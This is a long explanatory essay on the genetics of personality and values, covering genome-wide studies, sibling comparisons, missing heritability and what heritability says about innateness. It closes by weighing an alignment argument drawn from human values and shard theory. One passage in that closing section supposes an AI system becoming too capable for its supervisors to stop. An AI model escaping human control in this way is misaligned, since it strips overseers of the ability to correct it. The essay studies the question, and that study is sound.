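A genome-wide association study looks for DNA variants linked to a trait without guessing in advance which ones matter. Researchers measure hundreds of thousands of places where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA, and infer millions more from the measured places nearby. At each place a person has zero, one or two copies of a given variant, and the researchers check whether trait scores rise or fall with the number of copies. Suppose agreeableness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and people with zero, one and two copies average 50.0,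 50.1 and 50.2. The variant's effect is then 0.1 points per copy, or one hundredth of a standard deviation.

This amounts to about a million independent tests, so researchers divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by a million and accept only p-values below 0.00000005. In a sample of 4,000, the size of an early Big Five study from 2010, a variant would have to explain about 0.7% of the variance to have an even chance of passing. No variant in that study passed. In a sample of 611,000, a variant needs to explain only 0.005% to have the same chance, which is roughly the effect in the example.

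Researchers can estimate the heritability due to common variants without knowing which variants affect a trait. One method is to test whether pairs of unrelated people with slightly more similar DNA also have more similar traits. Power and Pluess (2015), in *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*, applied this method to 5,011 Europeans and estimated 15% for neuroticism and 21% for openness, each with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

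Another method needs only the results of an association study. Neighbouring variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so a variant with many correlated neighbours also picks up their effects. Its expected test statistic is roughly:

χ² = 1 + confounding + (N × h² / M) × ℓ

Here N is the number of people, h² the heritability, M the number of variants, and ℓ a measure of how strongly the variant correlates with its neighbours. Differences in ancestry tend to raise the statistic for all variants by a similar amount, while heritability raises it most for variants with a high ℓ, so researchers can estimate the two effects separately.

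Both methods should give lower estimates than twin studies. As *Familial Influences on Neuroticism and Education in the UK Biobank* explains, they measure only the additive effects of common variants and of any other variants usually inherited with them.

### Why researchers compare siblings

A genetic variant can be correlated with a trait without affecting it. *Heritability* quotes Turkheimer's example of a population of Asian and European immigrants to the United States, in which any variant more common in Asia would seem to predict the use of chopsticks. Similarly, if a variant happens to be more common in poor families and poverty shortens children's schooling, the variant would seem to predict less schooling even if it had no effect on it.

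Siblings have the same ancestry and grow up in the same family. Each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random, so comparing siblings resembles an experiment in which chance assigns the variants. If a variant is still associated with the trait among siblings, ancestry and family background can't be the reason.

Single variants have effects too small for this test, so researchers usually give each person a polygenic score, which adds up many variants weighted by their estimated effects. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* describes two versions of the test. Researchers can test whether the difference between siblings' scores predicts the difference in their traits, or whether a child's score predicts the child's trait after controlling for the parents' scores.

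One polygenic score for education explained 11% of the variance among unrelated people but only 3% to 4% between siblings. With a later score, controlling for parents' DNA reduced the figure from 13% to 3%. For height, the same control reduced it only from 34% to 28%. In *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay*, the effects of scores for occupational status fell by more than half among siblings.

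Siblings can also influence each other, which complicates the comparison. In simulations, Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024, *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*) found that sibling comparisons generally fail to isolate the effect of a person's own genes. Valstad, Eilertsen and colleagues (2026, *Indirect genetic effects of siblings*) point out that many family designs assume siblings don't influence each other. It is therefore useful to check the results against parents' DNA in a separate sample.

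### A million people and the Big Five

The largest study of this kind for personality is *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), which a consortium led by the psychologist Ted Schwaba published in Nature in September. It combined 46 cohorts, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people depending on the trait, and up to 50,725 in the within-family analysis. The consortium found 1,260 variants associated with the Big Five, 824 of them new.

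Common variants explained 4.8% to 9.3% of the variance in each trait. Assuming typical measurement reliability, the range was 9.3% to 13.3%. The consortium added this second range after a referee objected to figures that assumed perfect measurement (Nature's *Peer Review File*).

Unlike education, personality showed little confounding by family. The consortium tested its polygenic scores in British and Dutch twins. The table gives the difference in each trait, in standard deviations, per standard deviation of the score.

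| Trait | Across the whole sample | Between fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.173 | 0.201 |
| Agreeableness | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.169 | 0.150 |
| Neuroticism | 0.169 | 0.141 |
| Openness | 0.196 | 0.173 |
| Average | 0.165 | 0.158 |

The standard errors in the last column are about 0.02, so none of these differences is clearly real. In Iceland, the consortium controlled for parents' DNA in 34,506 people and again found little confounding. Conscientiousness showed some confounding, 8% the size of the total effect. Because influence between siblings doesn't bias this second test, the agreement between the two tests suggests that such influence is minor for personality.

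The study cannot reliably rule out small direct effects of parents' personalities on their children's, although Michel Nivard, one of the researchers, told Live Science (*1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*) that it had basically ruled out any simple social process by which parents directly influence personality. The test uses parents' polygenic scores, which are weak measures of their personalities. Suppose that a parent's trait raises the child's by 0.10 standard deviations for each standard deviation. The parent's score predicts the parent's own trait at about 0.165, so its effect on the child would be about 0.017 (0.10 × 0.165), barely above the 0.015 or so that the consortium estimates it could detect. For agreeableness the expected effect would be 0.012, too small to detect reliably. A referee made the same general point, that the results rule out large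 confounding better than small confounding, and the consortium softened its wording.

### Agreeableness, the nearest trait to prosociality

Agreeableness, which covers compassion, respectfulness and trust, had the lowest heritability from common variants, 4.8%. It also had the fewest associated variants, 39, compared with 706 for neuroticism. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* had reported the first three for agreeableness only in 2024, so 39 is a large advance. If each of the 39 explains about 0.005% of the variance, together they explain about 0.2%. The rest of the 4.8% must come from variants whose effects are too small to identify one by one.

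The associations were also less consistent across cohorts for agreeableness than for the other four traits. The genetic correlation between pairs of cohorts averaged 0.45 for agreeableness, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for the others. When the researchers grouped the cohorts by characteristics such as region, questionnaire and age, the average was 0.72 for agreeableness and 0.90 for the others.

Schwaba and colleagues suggest that cultures may differ in what they consider agreeable. If a variant made people more sarcastic, and Americans found sarcasm ruder than the British do, the variant would be associated with low agreeableness mainly in the United States. They call this example contrived, and nobody has tested the explanation. Questionnaires may also differ in how much they cover compassion, politeness or trust, and these traits may not share the same genetic influences.

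This inconsistency probably lowers the heritability estimate, because pooling cohorts dilutes any effect found in only some of them. If there were many cohorts of equal size, the pooled estimate would be about 0.45 times the heritability within a single cohort, which would put the single-cohort figure at nearly 11%. The real cohorts are very unequal in size, so the single-cohort figure is probably between 5% and 11%. The same calculation gives 10% to 13% for the other four traits, so agreeableness may be no less heritable than they are within one group of people answering one questionnaire.

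The comparison between twins matters more than any of these percentages. The polygenic score predicted which fraternal twin was more agreeable, with an effect of 0.125 and a standard error of 0.019. Chance, ancestry, family wealth and special treatment of identical twins are all very unlikely explanations. But the score explains less than 2% of the variance, so it is nearly useless for predicting how agreeable any one person will be.

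### Empathy, economic preferences and politics

The first genome-wide study of self-reported empathy was much smaller. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier, Toro and colleagues, 2018) used answers to the 60-question Empathy Quotient from 46,861 customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe. No variant passed the threshold, which is unsurprising because in a sample of that size a variant would need to explain over 0.06% of the variance to have an even chance of passing.

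Common variants together explained 11% of the variance in empathy, with a standard error of 1.4 points. This is about a third of the twin heritability that Warrier and colleagues cite and less than a quarter of the 48% that Abramson and colleagues found for emotional empathy. The questionnaire has a test–retest reliability of 0.83, so measurement error can explain only a little of the gap.

The questionnaire may also measure more than empathy. Its scores had a genetic correlation of 0.45 with extraversion, perhaps because sociable people describe themselves as good with others. The questionnaire scores correlate at only about 0.10 with scores on the test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. None of the 11 most promising variants reached significance in a study of that test.

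The main early study is *The genetic architecture of economic and political preferences* (Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues, 2012). The researchers studied members of the Swedish Twin Registry who had answered questions on risk, patience, fairness, trust and five political topics, including immigration and foreign policy. Their DNA results partly supported the twin estimates, and they concluded that many genetic variants with small effects contribute to these preferences. In a blog post of the same name, Collins says the measured DNA explains about half of the twin heritability.

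For political attitudes, the DNA-based estimate is half the twin estimate, a closer match than for personality, but the match could be misleading. The DNA-based estimate comes from comparing unrelated people, so family background and ancestry can inflate it, as they do for education. Schwaba and colleagues list political preferences and religiosity among the traits on which couples are especially alike, whereas the consortium found a genetic correlation between spouses of only about 0.02 for agreeableness. The reassuring within-family results for the Big Five therefore don't carry over to political attitudes, which need their own sibling comparisons.

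### Four explanations for missing heritability

A referee of the Big Five study, who disclaimed expertise in genetics, called the DNA estimates "disturbingly small" next to those from twins. He or she found it hard not to conclude that genes matter far less than people had thought, while accepting that there are complicated reasons not to. There are four main explanations, and each of them could account for part of the gap:

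- **Rare variants.** Standard studies largely miss variants that few people carry, as well as larger changes such as duplicated stretches of DNA.
- **Non-additive effects.** Variants may matter in combination, which a method that adds up single effects can't detect.
- **Inflated twin estimates.** Identical twins may be alike, or describe themselves as alike, for reasons other than their genes.
- **Measurement.** Very large studies often rely on short questionnaires, which lower heritability.

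Measurement error can't explain much of the gap between twin and DNA-based estimates for personality. For conscientiousness, the DNA-based estimate would rise from 7.1% to 9.6% if the trait were measured with typical reliability, and to only 11.2% if it were measured perfectly.

The other explanations predict different correlations between relatives. Suppose twin studies estimate heritability at 0.40, common variants explain 0.10, and the shared environment has no effect. In the second row of the table, the missing 0.30 comes from pairs of variants. Siblings share about a quarter of these pairs, and cousins share about one in 64.

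| Explanation of the gap | Identical twins raised apart | Siblings | Cousins | Birth parent and adopted-away child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare variants | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Non-additive effects | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Inflated twin estimates | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

If the DNA studies measured the trait poorly but the family studies measured it well, the correlations between relatives would be the same as if rare variants explained the lower DNA estimates. Data on cousins help little in practice, because distinguishing a correlation of 0.05 from one of 0.02 would take many thousands of pairs.

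Identical twins raised apart have personality correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, far above 0.10, which is evidence against inflation explaining the whole gap. The correlations between other relatives fit non-additive effects best. *Heritability* cites a large study of neuroticism in which identical twins correlated at 0.42 to 0.49, siblings at 0.07 to 0.14, and parents and children at 0.12 to 0.19. If the effects were all additive, whether from rare or common variants, siblings would correlate above 0.20. The low heritability of personality in adoption studies also suggests non-additive effects.

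Byrnes thinks that non-additive effects account for most of the missing heritability of adult personality. Genes can have such effects without interacting inside a cell. Serious sports injuries, for instance, might happen mainly to people who both seek thrills and have weak bones. If 1,000 variants affect thrill-seeking and another 1,000 affect bone strength, a million pairs of variants affect injuries, although the two sets may act in different parts of the body. Personality could work similarly if, for example, some people seek company to be loved and others to be feared.

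Studies that search for such interactions have found little, but Byrnes replies that each interaction would be far too small to detect, and that these studies mostly examined traits like height and blood pressure. The reply is fair, but it also means that searching for individual interactions can't confirm his theory. The evidence has to come from comparing relatives, but Schwaba and colleagues note that siblings may exaggerate their differences on questionnaires, which would lower their correlation without any genetic interaction.

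In its reply in the Nature file, the consortium answered the referee with estimates from a newer method. Siblings share half of their DNA on average, but the share varies, mostly between 40% and 60%. If heritability is 0.40, siblings who share 55% should correlate at 0.22 and those who share 45% at 0.18. Detecting such a small difference takes tens of thousands of pairs, but the method doesn't need the equal environments assumption. The consortium cites heritabilities of 34% for well-being and 44% for risk-taking from Markel and colleagues (2025), and 48% from Yengo and colleagues (2025) for whether people would rather talk or listen. It says these were the only such estimates for personality traits.

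These figures are close to twin estimates, so they are strong evidence against the view that twin studies are mostly wrong. But they can't distinguish the effects of rare variants from non-additive effects, such as those that depend on a pair of variants. Siblings who share 45% of their variants share about 20% of the pairs, and those who share 55% share about 30%. The difference is ten percentage points for both single variants and pairs, so the method counts the effects of both in full. The three traits also aren't close to kindness or moral judgement.

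Nivard told Live Science that both rare variants and inflated twin ratings may contribute to the gap between twin and DNA estimates. For personality, a mixture of non-additive genetic effects and some inflation best fits the data from relatives. The contribution of rare variants is unknown. Judging by the twin correlations, the same mixture may also fit benevolence, but it fits conservatism less well.

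### From variants to behaviour

DNA studies have established that genes have some influence on personality and that this influence is spread over thousands of variants, but its size is still uncertain. The heritability of a trait like agreeableness could be 0.10 if only common variants matter, or 0.40 or more if the twin studies are right.

They also reveal little about how a variant affects behaviour. A variant may influence which environments people choose, and those environments may then affect their behaviour. The consortium found that people with high polygenic scores for openness tended to move to cosmopolitan neighbourhoods by midlife, which may have made them even more open. A variant's effect may also depend on how other people respond. *Heritability* describes the sociologist Christopher Jencks's example of an imaginary society that despises red hair, where a red-haired child would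 do worse than her brown-haired sister. A sibling comparison would correctly show that the variants for red hair made a difference, but not that the cause was other people's prejudice.

The biological clues are still general. Variants in genes active in the brain account for a disproportionate share of the heritability of personality, while variants in genes active only in tissues such as skin or blood account for almost none. Turkheimer doubts that such findings will ever explain a trait, while Byrnes thinks a link to something more specific, such as dopamine, would be a useful hint. The Big Five study found no strong signal in regions related to dopamine or serotonin, although both have long been central to theories of personality.

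## Deciding what a heritability figure says about innate values

If larger DNA studies one day put the heritability of agreeableness at exactly 0.40, that number would not show that kindness is partly inborn, that kind people will stay kind, or that parents and schools can do little about unkind ones. Many people would draw these conclusions, but each needs its own evidence, and twin studies are the wrong source of evidence for some of them.

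### Heritable, innate, stable and hard to change

A trait is heritable if differences in it between people correlate with genetic differences. It is innate if nearly everyone who grows up in a normal environment develops it without being taught. In *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, the philosopher Ned Block (1996) calls such traits genetically determined and points out that this everyday idea, unlike heritability, has no numerical measure. A trait is stable if people keep it, or keep their rank in it, over the years. It is hard to change if nothing people could reasonably do would alter it much.

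A trait can be heritable, innate, lasting or hard to change without being any of the other three. Divorce is heritable, but it isn't innate, many divorced people remarry, and a new law can make divorce common or impossible. Milk teeth are innate, but nearly every child has them, so there is little variation for genes to explain. They also fall out by about age 12, and a dentist can remove them sooner. Most men keep one surname for life, though they had to learn it and could change it by filling in a form. No treatment cures a cold, but catching one depends largely on exposure, and it is gone within a fortnight.

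People most often confuse the first two. Having two arms is innate but barely heritable, and Block says the same of having five fingers. His opposite example is wearing earrings, which was highly heritable when only women wore them, because a chromosomal difference predicted almost perfectly who had them. When men started wearing them too, the heritability fell, although nobody's genes had changed.

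Charney (2016), in *Genes, behavior, and behavior genetics*, collects less fanciful examples, including published heritabilities of 52% for texting and 65% for being a born-again Christian. He suspects that such estimates are wrong. But the texting estimate is quite possible if inherited differences in, say, sociability affect how much people use whatever means of communication they have. It would be absurd if heritability measured innateness, since nobody sent texts fifty years ago. His examples are therefore a better argument against reading heritability as innateness than against twin studies.

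### What everyone inherits

Suppose genes give every healthy person brain circuits that make another person's distress unpleasant to watch, and these circuits add 30 points to everyone's score on an empathy test, raising the average from 20 to 50. Adding 30 points to every score doesn't change the differences between people, so a twin study would find the same variance, twin correlations and heritability with or without the circuits.

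Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, make this point with an example about house fires. In one neighbourhood, investigators find that the houses that burned had space heaters and the others didn't, so heaters account for all of the variation. But every house there is made of combustible wood and covered in flammable paint. Across the river, where the houses are aluminium with fire-retardant paint, just as many heaters cause no fires. The investigators would miss the role of the wood and paint because every house they studied had both.

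Heritability measures how much of the variation among people comes from genetic differences, so it doesn't capture a capacity for empathy that everyone inherits. The twin estimate of 48% for emotional empathy applies to why some people feel more than others, and can't explain why people feel anything for each other at all. A low estimate wouldn't show that empathy is learned, either. If one version of a gene is much better for survival than the others, natural selection can spread it until everybody has it, and it then contributes nothing to heritability.

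Evidence for universal inherited machinery has to come from other kinds of research. Studies of infants are useful because infants have had little time to learn. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported in 2007 that babies of six and ten months preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who got in the way, but when 37 laboratories repeated the experiment together, they found no such preference. Regularities across cultures are a second source. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) read ethnographic records of 60 societies and found that people almost without exception approved of seven kinds of cooperation, including helping kin and returning favours. This could reflect shared biology, or societies could have found similar answers to similar problems. Studies of other animals and of the brain can help to decide between these explanations. Prairie voles groom a distressed companion, but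 stop when researchers block the hormone oxytocin in one region of the brain. A similar mechanism in humans would be much more direct evidence of inherited machinery than any twin correlation.

### Two cultures with the same heritability

Heritability also doesn't show whether a whole group could change. Suppose two cultures of equal size average 40 and 60 on a scale of concern for strangers. Within each, the variance is 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points) and the heritability is 0.50. The cultures don't differ genetically, and the 20-point gap comes entirely from how each brings up its children.

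If researchers pool the two cultures, the overall average is 50. Each culture's average is 10 points from that, which adds 10², or 100, to the variance. The genetic variance is still 50, but the total variance is now 200, so the heritability is 0.25.

The table shows what twin studies would find if genetic effects were additive and differences between families within a culture had no effect.

| | Either culture alone | Both cultures pooled |
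|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 100 | 200 |
| Identical twins' correlation | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Fraternal twins' correlation | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Heritability | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shared environment | 0 | 0.50 |
| Non-shared environment | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Twins grow up in the same culture, so in the pooled data the cultural gap makes the twins within both kinds of pair more alike and counts as shared environment. A researcher who studied only one culture would never see this gap, and would correctly report that the shared environment had no effect there. Yet about 98% of people in the second culture care more about strangers than the average member of the first does, purely because of upbringing.

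A finding of "little shared environment" therefore means the differences between the homes in the sample did little to make siblings alike. It doesn't cover what all those homes had in common, or kinds of home that the sample left out. *Heritability* limits the finding to adults in developed countries who did not grow up in extreme poverty. Within those limits, learning that a child's adoptive parents had divorced or had problems with drugs would hardly help anyone guess whether the child would become an anxious adult.

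The biologist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in 1970, using plants. Block retells it with genetically varied seed corn. A gardener grows one handful in a good nutrient solution and another in a poor one, keeping conditions uniform within each group. Height differences within each group are then entirely genetic, so heritability is 100% in both, but the difference between the groups is entirely environmental. Block adds that the stunted plants could even have the genes for greater height.

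Lewontin was replying to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had used the heritability of IQ among white Americans to argue for genetic differences between white and black Americans. The corn example shows why that inference fails. It also shows why a heritability estimate from one population can't be assumed to hold in another. If some of the seeds in the good solution were moved to the poor one, the heritability of height would change across all the seeds that started in the good solution.

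The same thing happens in real populations. Researchers have often put the heritability of height at close to 90%, but Moore and Shenk report that South Koreans are on average nearly five inches taller than North Koreans, who have much the same gene pool. Block cites Dutch 18-year-olds, whose average score on an intelligence test rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982. Values can change as fast. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and 70% in 2021. Genes can't have changed enough in 25 years to explain that rise, even though political opinions are about one-third heritable among American twins.

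### Genes that act through other people

Even within one population, a heritability of 0.50 doesn't show what the genes do. The standard illustration is Jencks's imaginary society that despises red hair. Block works out what a twin study would find in a version where adults regularly beat red-haired children over the head, lowering their IQs. Identical twins always match in hair colour, so they would also match in whether they suffer this damage, whatever kind of family they come from, and the measured heritability of IQ would go up.

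Block calls this an indirect genetic effect. The gene affects hair through the body's chemistry but affects IQ only through what other people do. Twin studies count the whole effect as genetic because of an unstated convention that an outcome is genetic if a genetic difference helps to produce it, even where an environmental difference was just as necessary. Under the opposite convention, the beatings would count as environmental and heritability would be lower.

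Something similar could easily happen with kindness. Suppose adults are warmer towards children with attractive faces, and children who receive more warmth become kinder. Genes that shape the nose and jaw would then add to the heritability of kindness, even though they affect it only through how adults treat the child.

*Heritability* points out that such pathways belong in the estimate by definition, but Block also objects to how researchers would treat them in practice. He expects that researchers who discovered something as unjust as the beatings would subtract its effect, but leave in all the indirect effects that nobody has noticed. What counts as genetic would then depend partly on what researchers know and disapprove of. Nobody has measured how much of the heritability of values is indirect, so an estimate of 0.40 is compatible with substantial inborn differences in concern for others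 or with very small ones.

### How culture changes the estimate

Lewontin treated the environment as varying from place to place. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2022), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, add that it changes over time in partly predictable ways, because people invent things and copy each other. Their simplest example is skin cancer. Fair skin raises the risk in strong sunlight, so genes for skin colour matter a great deal in a sunny country without sunscreen. As sunscreen and hats spread, these genes matter less and the heritability of skin cancer should fall. Uchiyama and colleagues call this masking. Tanning salons would unmask the genes. They know of no study that has tested these predictions for skin cancer.

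In a 2008 study, the heritability of reading and spelling scores among Australian twins was 0.84 in kindergarten and 0.80 a year later. Among Swedish and Norwegian twins, it rose from 0.33 to 0.79 over the same period. Australian schools begin teaching children to read in kindergarten, while Scandinavian schools wait until the next year. Until then, a Scandinavian child's reading depended mostly on how much her parents had taught her. Once every child had lessons, differences in parents' teaching mattered less, and the share of variation due to the shared environment fell by almost as much as heritability rose.

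This is strong evidence that a heritability can more than double in a year because of the school timetable. The same could happen with values. If every school began to teach children to share in the same way, the average child might become more generous while the heritability of generosity went up. The rise in heritability would then be a sign that the teaching had worked. Uchiyama and colleagues also cite a case closer to values, in which the heritability of Americans' number of children rose considerably in the mid-20th century, probably because new social values gave people more freedom to follow their own inclinations.

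From such cases, they predict that the heritability of traits people learn from each other will usually be higher in culturally uniform societies than in diverse ones. Existing twin samples are badly suited to testing this prediction. By their count, only 2% of the twins in the collection by Polderman and colleagues came from outside the West and northeast Asia.

Twenty-nine commentaries responded to the paper. Some behaviour geneticists replied that they had long been doing much of what it asked for, including testing whether heritability varies with family income and between countries. Others objected that nobody should expect a heritability estimate to hold everywhere. The geneticist Abdel Abdellaoui was more welcoming. In *The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022), he supported the idea that measuring culture better could reveal more about genetic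 effects. In *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, Morris (2025) adds in defence of heritability that estimates of the non-shared environment can be just as local.

These replies show that a local estimate can still be a good one. An unemployment rate also applies to only one country at one time, and economists find it useful. But even if the replies are right, the estimate is still local, which is the point that matters for human values. The American and Australian twin studies hardly agreed on which political opinions were more heritable, even though both countries are rich and English-speaking. Nobody knows what twin studies of loyalty or purity would find in rural India.

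### Turkheimer's laws and the gloomy prospect

In 2000 Turkheimer summed up the findings of behavioural genetics in three laws. The first is that all human behavioural traits are heritable. The second is that growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes. The third is that a substantial part of the variation in complex behaviour comes from neither genes nor families. Studies of adults' values mostly fit these laws, though American party affiliation is an exception to the second.

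The first law makes the finding that kindness is heritable much less interesting. If watching television is heritable too, as Block reports, we can't use heritability to identify the traits that evolution made innate.

Turkheimer also denied that the second law was a victory for nature over nurture. Identical and fraternal twins have two known degrees of genetic similarity, so researchers can measure the total effect of genes without knowing what any gene does. They have no comparable pairs for measuring the total effect of the environment. Turkheimer asked readers to imagine "identical environmental twins", who have had exactly the same experiences moment by moment, and other pairs who have shared a random half of their experiences. With such pairs, researchers could measure the environment's total effect just as precisely, but they still wouldn't know how it worked.

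The third law raised the question of what makes siblings so different. In 1987 the behavioural geneticists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels proposed that the cause was measurable differences in siblings' lives, such as how their parents treated each of them. They also mentioned a "gloomy prospect", that the important events might be accidents, illnesses and other strokes of luck that follow no system. Turkheimer says in the interview *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability* that Plomin raised this idea only to dismiss it, but Turkheimer thinks it is true. In the 43 studies that he and Mary Waldron reviewed, measured differences in siblings' lives typically explained less than 2% of the variance.

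Turkheimer argues that an event's effect depends on everything that has happened to a person before. If so, families could affect each child a great deal without making siblings alike, so a low estimate for the shared environment wouldn't show that parents have no influence. This is hard to test because random events and undiscovered systematic ones look the same in twin data.

Turkheimer extended the gloomy prospect to DNA, predicting that links between genes and complex behaviour would mostly "fail to replicate and accumulate" into a coherent theory. Morris, one of his sharpest critics, argues that large genome-wide studies have proved this prediction inaccurate, and that Turkheimer underrates genetic findings because he fears that they threaten free will. Turkheimer's motive doesn't affect whether he is right, and the evidence on his prediction is mixed. Genetic associations with the Big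 Five do replicate and accumulate, but they don't yet explain how anyone becomes agreeable, which is the part of the prediction that Turkheimer cared about most.

Morris and Turkheimer also disagree about whether heritability measures how "genetic" a trait is. Turkheimer's *Understanding the Nature–Nurture Debate* (2024) treats this idea as a misconception. Morris answers that people who ask how genetic a trait is want to know how far genetic differences explain why people differ, which is what heritability measures. He is right about someone who asks why one friend is much kinder than another. But someone who asks whether human beings are kind by nature is asking about what people have in common, and Turkheimer's view fits that question better.

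### Genes and stability in adult life

Apart from heritability itself, stability is the only one of the four claims that twin studies can test directly. In *Personality stability and change in early adulthood* (1993), McGue, Bacon and Lykken tested 79 identical and 48 fraternal pairs at an average age of about 20 and again ten years later. They attributed roughly 80% of the stability in the twins' personality scores to genes, and most of the change to the environment. The 80% figure is imprecise because there were so few pairs. It is higher than the heritability at either age partly because passing moods and measurement errors add to the differences between people at each age but not to stability.

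Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014) pooled far more data in *Genetic and environmental continuity in personality development*, a meta-analysis of 24 longitudinal studies with 21,057 pairs of twins and other siblings, from infancy to old age. Genes contributed moderately to the stability of personality throughout life, and their contribution changed little with age. The environment contributed almost nothing to stability in early childhood and a moderate amount in adulthood. Genes therefore account for much of the continuity in adult personality, but the increase in stability from childhood to adulthood comes mostly from the environment, perhaps because adults settle into jobs, marriages and circles of friends that keep them much as they are.

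These studies also follow people through fairly ordinary lives. They can't show whether a kind person would stay kind in a war or a cult, so strong genetic stability is weak evidence that a trait is hard to change.

The evidence for values is much thinner. Political attitudes come closest to personality, since their heritability seems to stay about the same from the early twenties onwards. But that finding comes from comparing adults of different ages, and a constant heritability doesn't prove that the same genes influence attitudes at every age. The German twin study of Schwartz's basic values surveyed each family only once.

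Heritability still puts a rough upper limit on the genetic share of stability in values, because genes can't contribute more to the correlation between two surveys than the heritability at each. In Leijen and colleagues' study of Dutch adults, scores on a single value correlated at 0.44 on average over 12 years. If heritability in these adults averaged 0.26, as it did in the German children, and exactly the same genes mattered throughout, genes would account for 0.26 of the 0.44, or about 60% of the stability. If adult heritability were 0.40, the limit would be about 90%. The true share could be well below either figure, and it probably varies between values, as heritability did among the German children.

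## Judging the argument from inherited values to AI training

A three-year-old who pats a crying friend will understand far more at thirty, and will usually still mind when a friend is upset. Optimists about AI alignment can build an argument on this:

1. Human values survive the growth from a child's intelligence to an adult's.
2. People acquire and keep these values mainly through ordinary learning, which strengthens thoughts and actions that turn out well.
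3. Gradient descent resembles this kind of learning.
4. So the values a network learns through gradient descent will probably survive its own growth in intelligence.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. If people stay kind because inherited circuits make other people's distress unpleasant throughout life, a network without such circuits may turn out quite differently. The human case would then give no reason to expect the network's values to last, though this wouldn't show that they will fail.

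Step 1 is also weaker than it looks. Intelligence grows fastest in childhood, when rankings in empathy are only weakly stable, as in the Colorado twins. Adults' values are much more stable, but their intelligence is hardly growing. So the argument has to be that, on average, children don't stop caring about others as they become more intelligent. That seems true, but twin studies can't explain it because they measure differences between people.

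The growth in ability is also modest, and nobody has become so much cleverer than everyone else that other people could no longer stop them. Adults who stay kind live among relatives, employers and police who would object if they didn't. Continual pressure from others is therefore a third possible explanation for their kindness. If it is the right one, their example gives little reassurance about an AI system that becomes too capable for its supervisors to stop.

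### Shard theory and the limits of the genome

The best-known attempt to explain human values through learning is *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), by Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. It gives the example of someone whose brain produces a reward when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to seek out friends and please them. Pope and Turner call this tendency a shard. A shard affects decisions mainly in situations like those in which it formed, and they define a person's values as the whole collection of shards.

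In this theory, genes supply fairly simple reward circuits and a learning process, while most of the brain's other circuits start out with largely random connections. Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* supports this by starting with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained network will contain some representation of trees, but the engineer can't write a program in advance to find it, because nobody knows where in the network it will form. The location of a person's concept of death likewise differs from brain to brain, so genes can't wire up a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of family, cheating on a partner and other people's status. Genes can only build detectors for things that reach the brain by a fixed route. For example, a circuit attached to the eye might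 trigger a reward in response to cute faces.

Concepts might still form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, in which case evolution could have produced a circuit that connects to that place. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit connected to the usual place would not reach the same concepts in their brains, yet they too come to care about other people.

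Readers suggested two ways around the problem. One reader pointed out that animals regulated hunger, danger and mating long before they had large brains, so genes could define goals through the body's internal signals and leave the brain to learn what in the world affects those signals. The other suggestion was "proxy matching", in which a simple inborn circuit picks out roughly the right target at a critical age and a learned circuit then replaces it. Imprinting seems to work this way. A duckling follows the first suitable moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother, and only later learns to recognise her properly.

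Neither suggestion requires genes to locate an adult concept in the cortex, so both are compatible with Turner's narrow claim. But they show that genes could aim learning at particular targets quite precisely. Turner has also become less sure of the narrow claim. In 2022 he estimated a 3% to 8% chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought. In 2024 he raised his estimate to 30%, after researchers found a way to confine some of a network's learning to chosen parts of it.

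### Miller's critique and the replies

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in 2022 that shard theory treats the mind as nearly a blank slate. He accepted that even blank-slate theories allow for a few inborn rewards, but thought behavioural genetics had ruled out a theory with so few.

His main evidence was that values are heritable, from food preferences to religiosity and political opinions. He also cited a 2019 meta-analysis of animal behaviour, in which 476 heritability estimates averaged 0.24. Pope replied that he would already have guessed that genes explain about half of the variance in values. He said that shard theory is about how genes affect values and does not require everyone to have the same reward circuits. He pointed to tame foxes, which breeders could hardly have produced if foxes didn't already differ in these circuits.

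Pope is right about this. Suppose Anna finds other people's smiles slightly more rewarding than Ben does, and neither starts out with any view about charity. Over twenty years Anna spends more time with people, gets thanked more often for helping and becomes the more generous of the two. She learned all of her generosity, but if the initial difference in reward was genetic, a twin study would count its effect as genetic too. Genes could also affect how people learn, for example by changing how curious a child is or how long her brain stays easy to change. A heritability near 0.50 is therefore compatible with people learning their values entirely within their own lifetimes.

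Byrnes makes a similar point about particular likes. He could list thousands of things he is fond of, such as a brand of chocolate, a river and a neighbour, and he obviously doesn't have a gene for each. He guesses that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. But he wouldn't call the circuits "crude", as Pope and Turner do. Miller has a good point here. A theory with a few simple rewards and one with a large, intricate set make different predictions about AI, and we can't use heritability to tell which theory is right.

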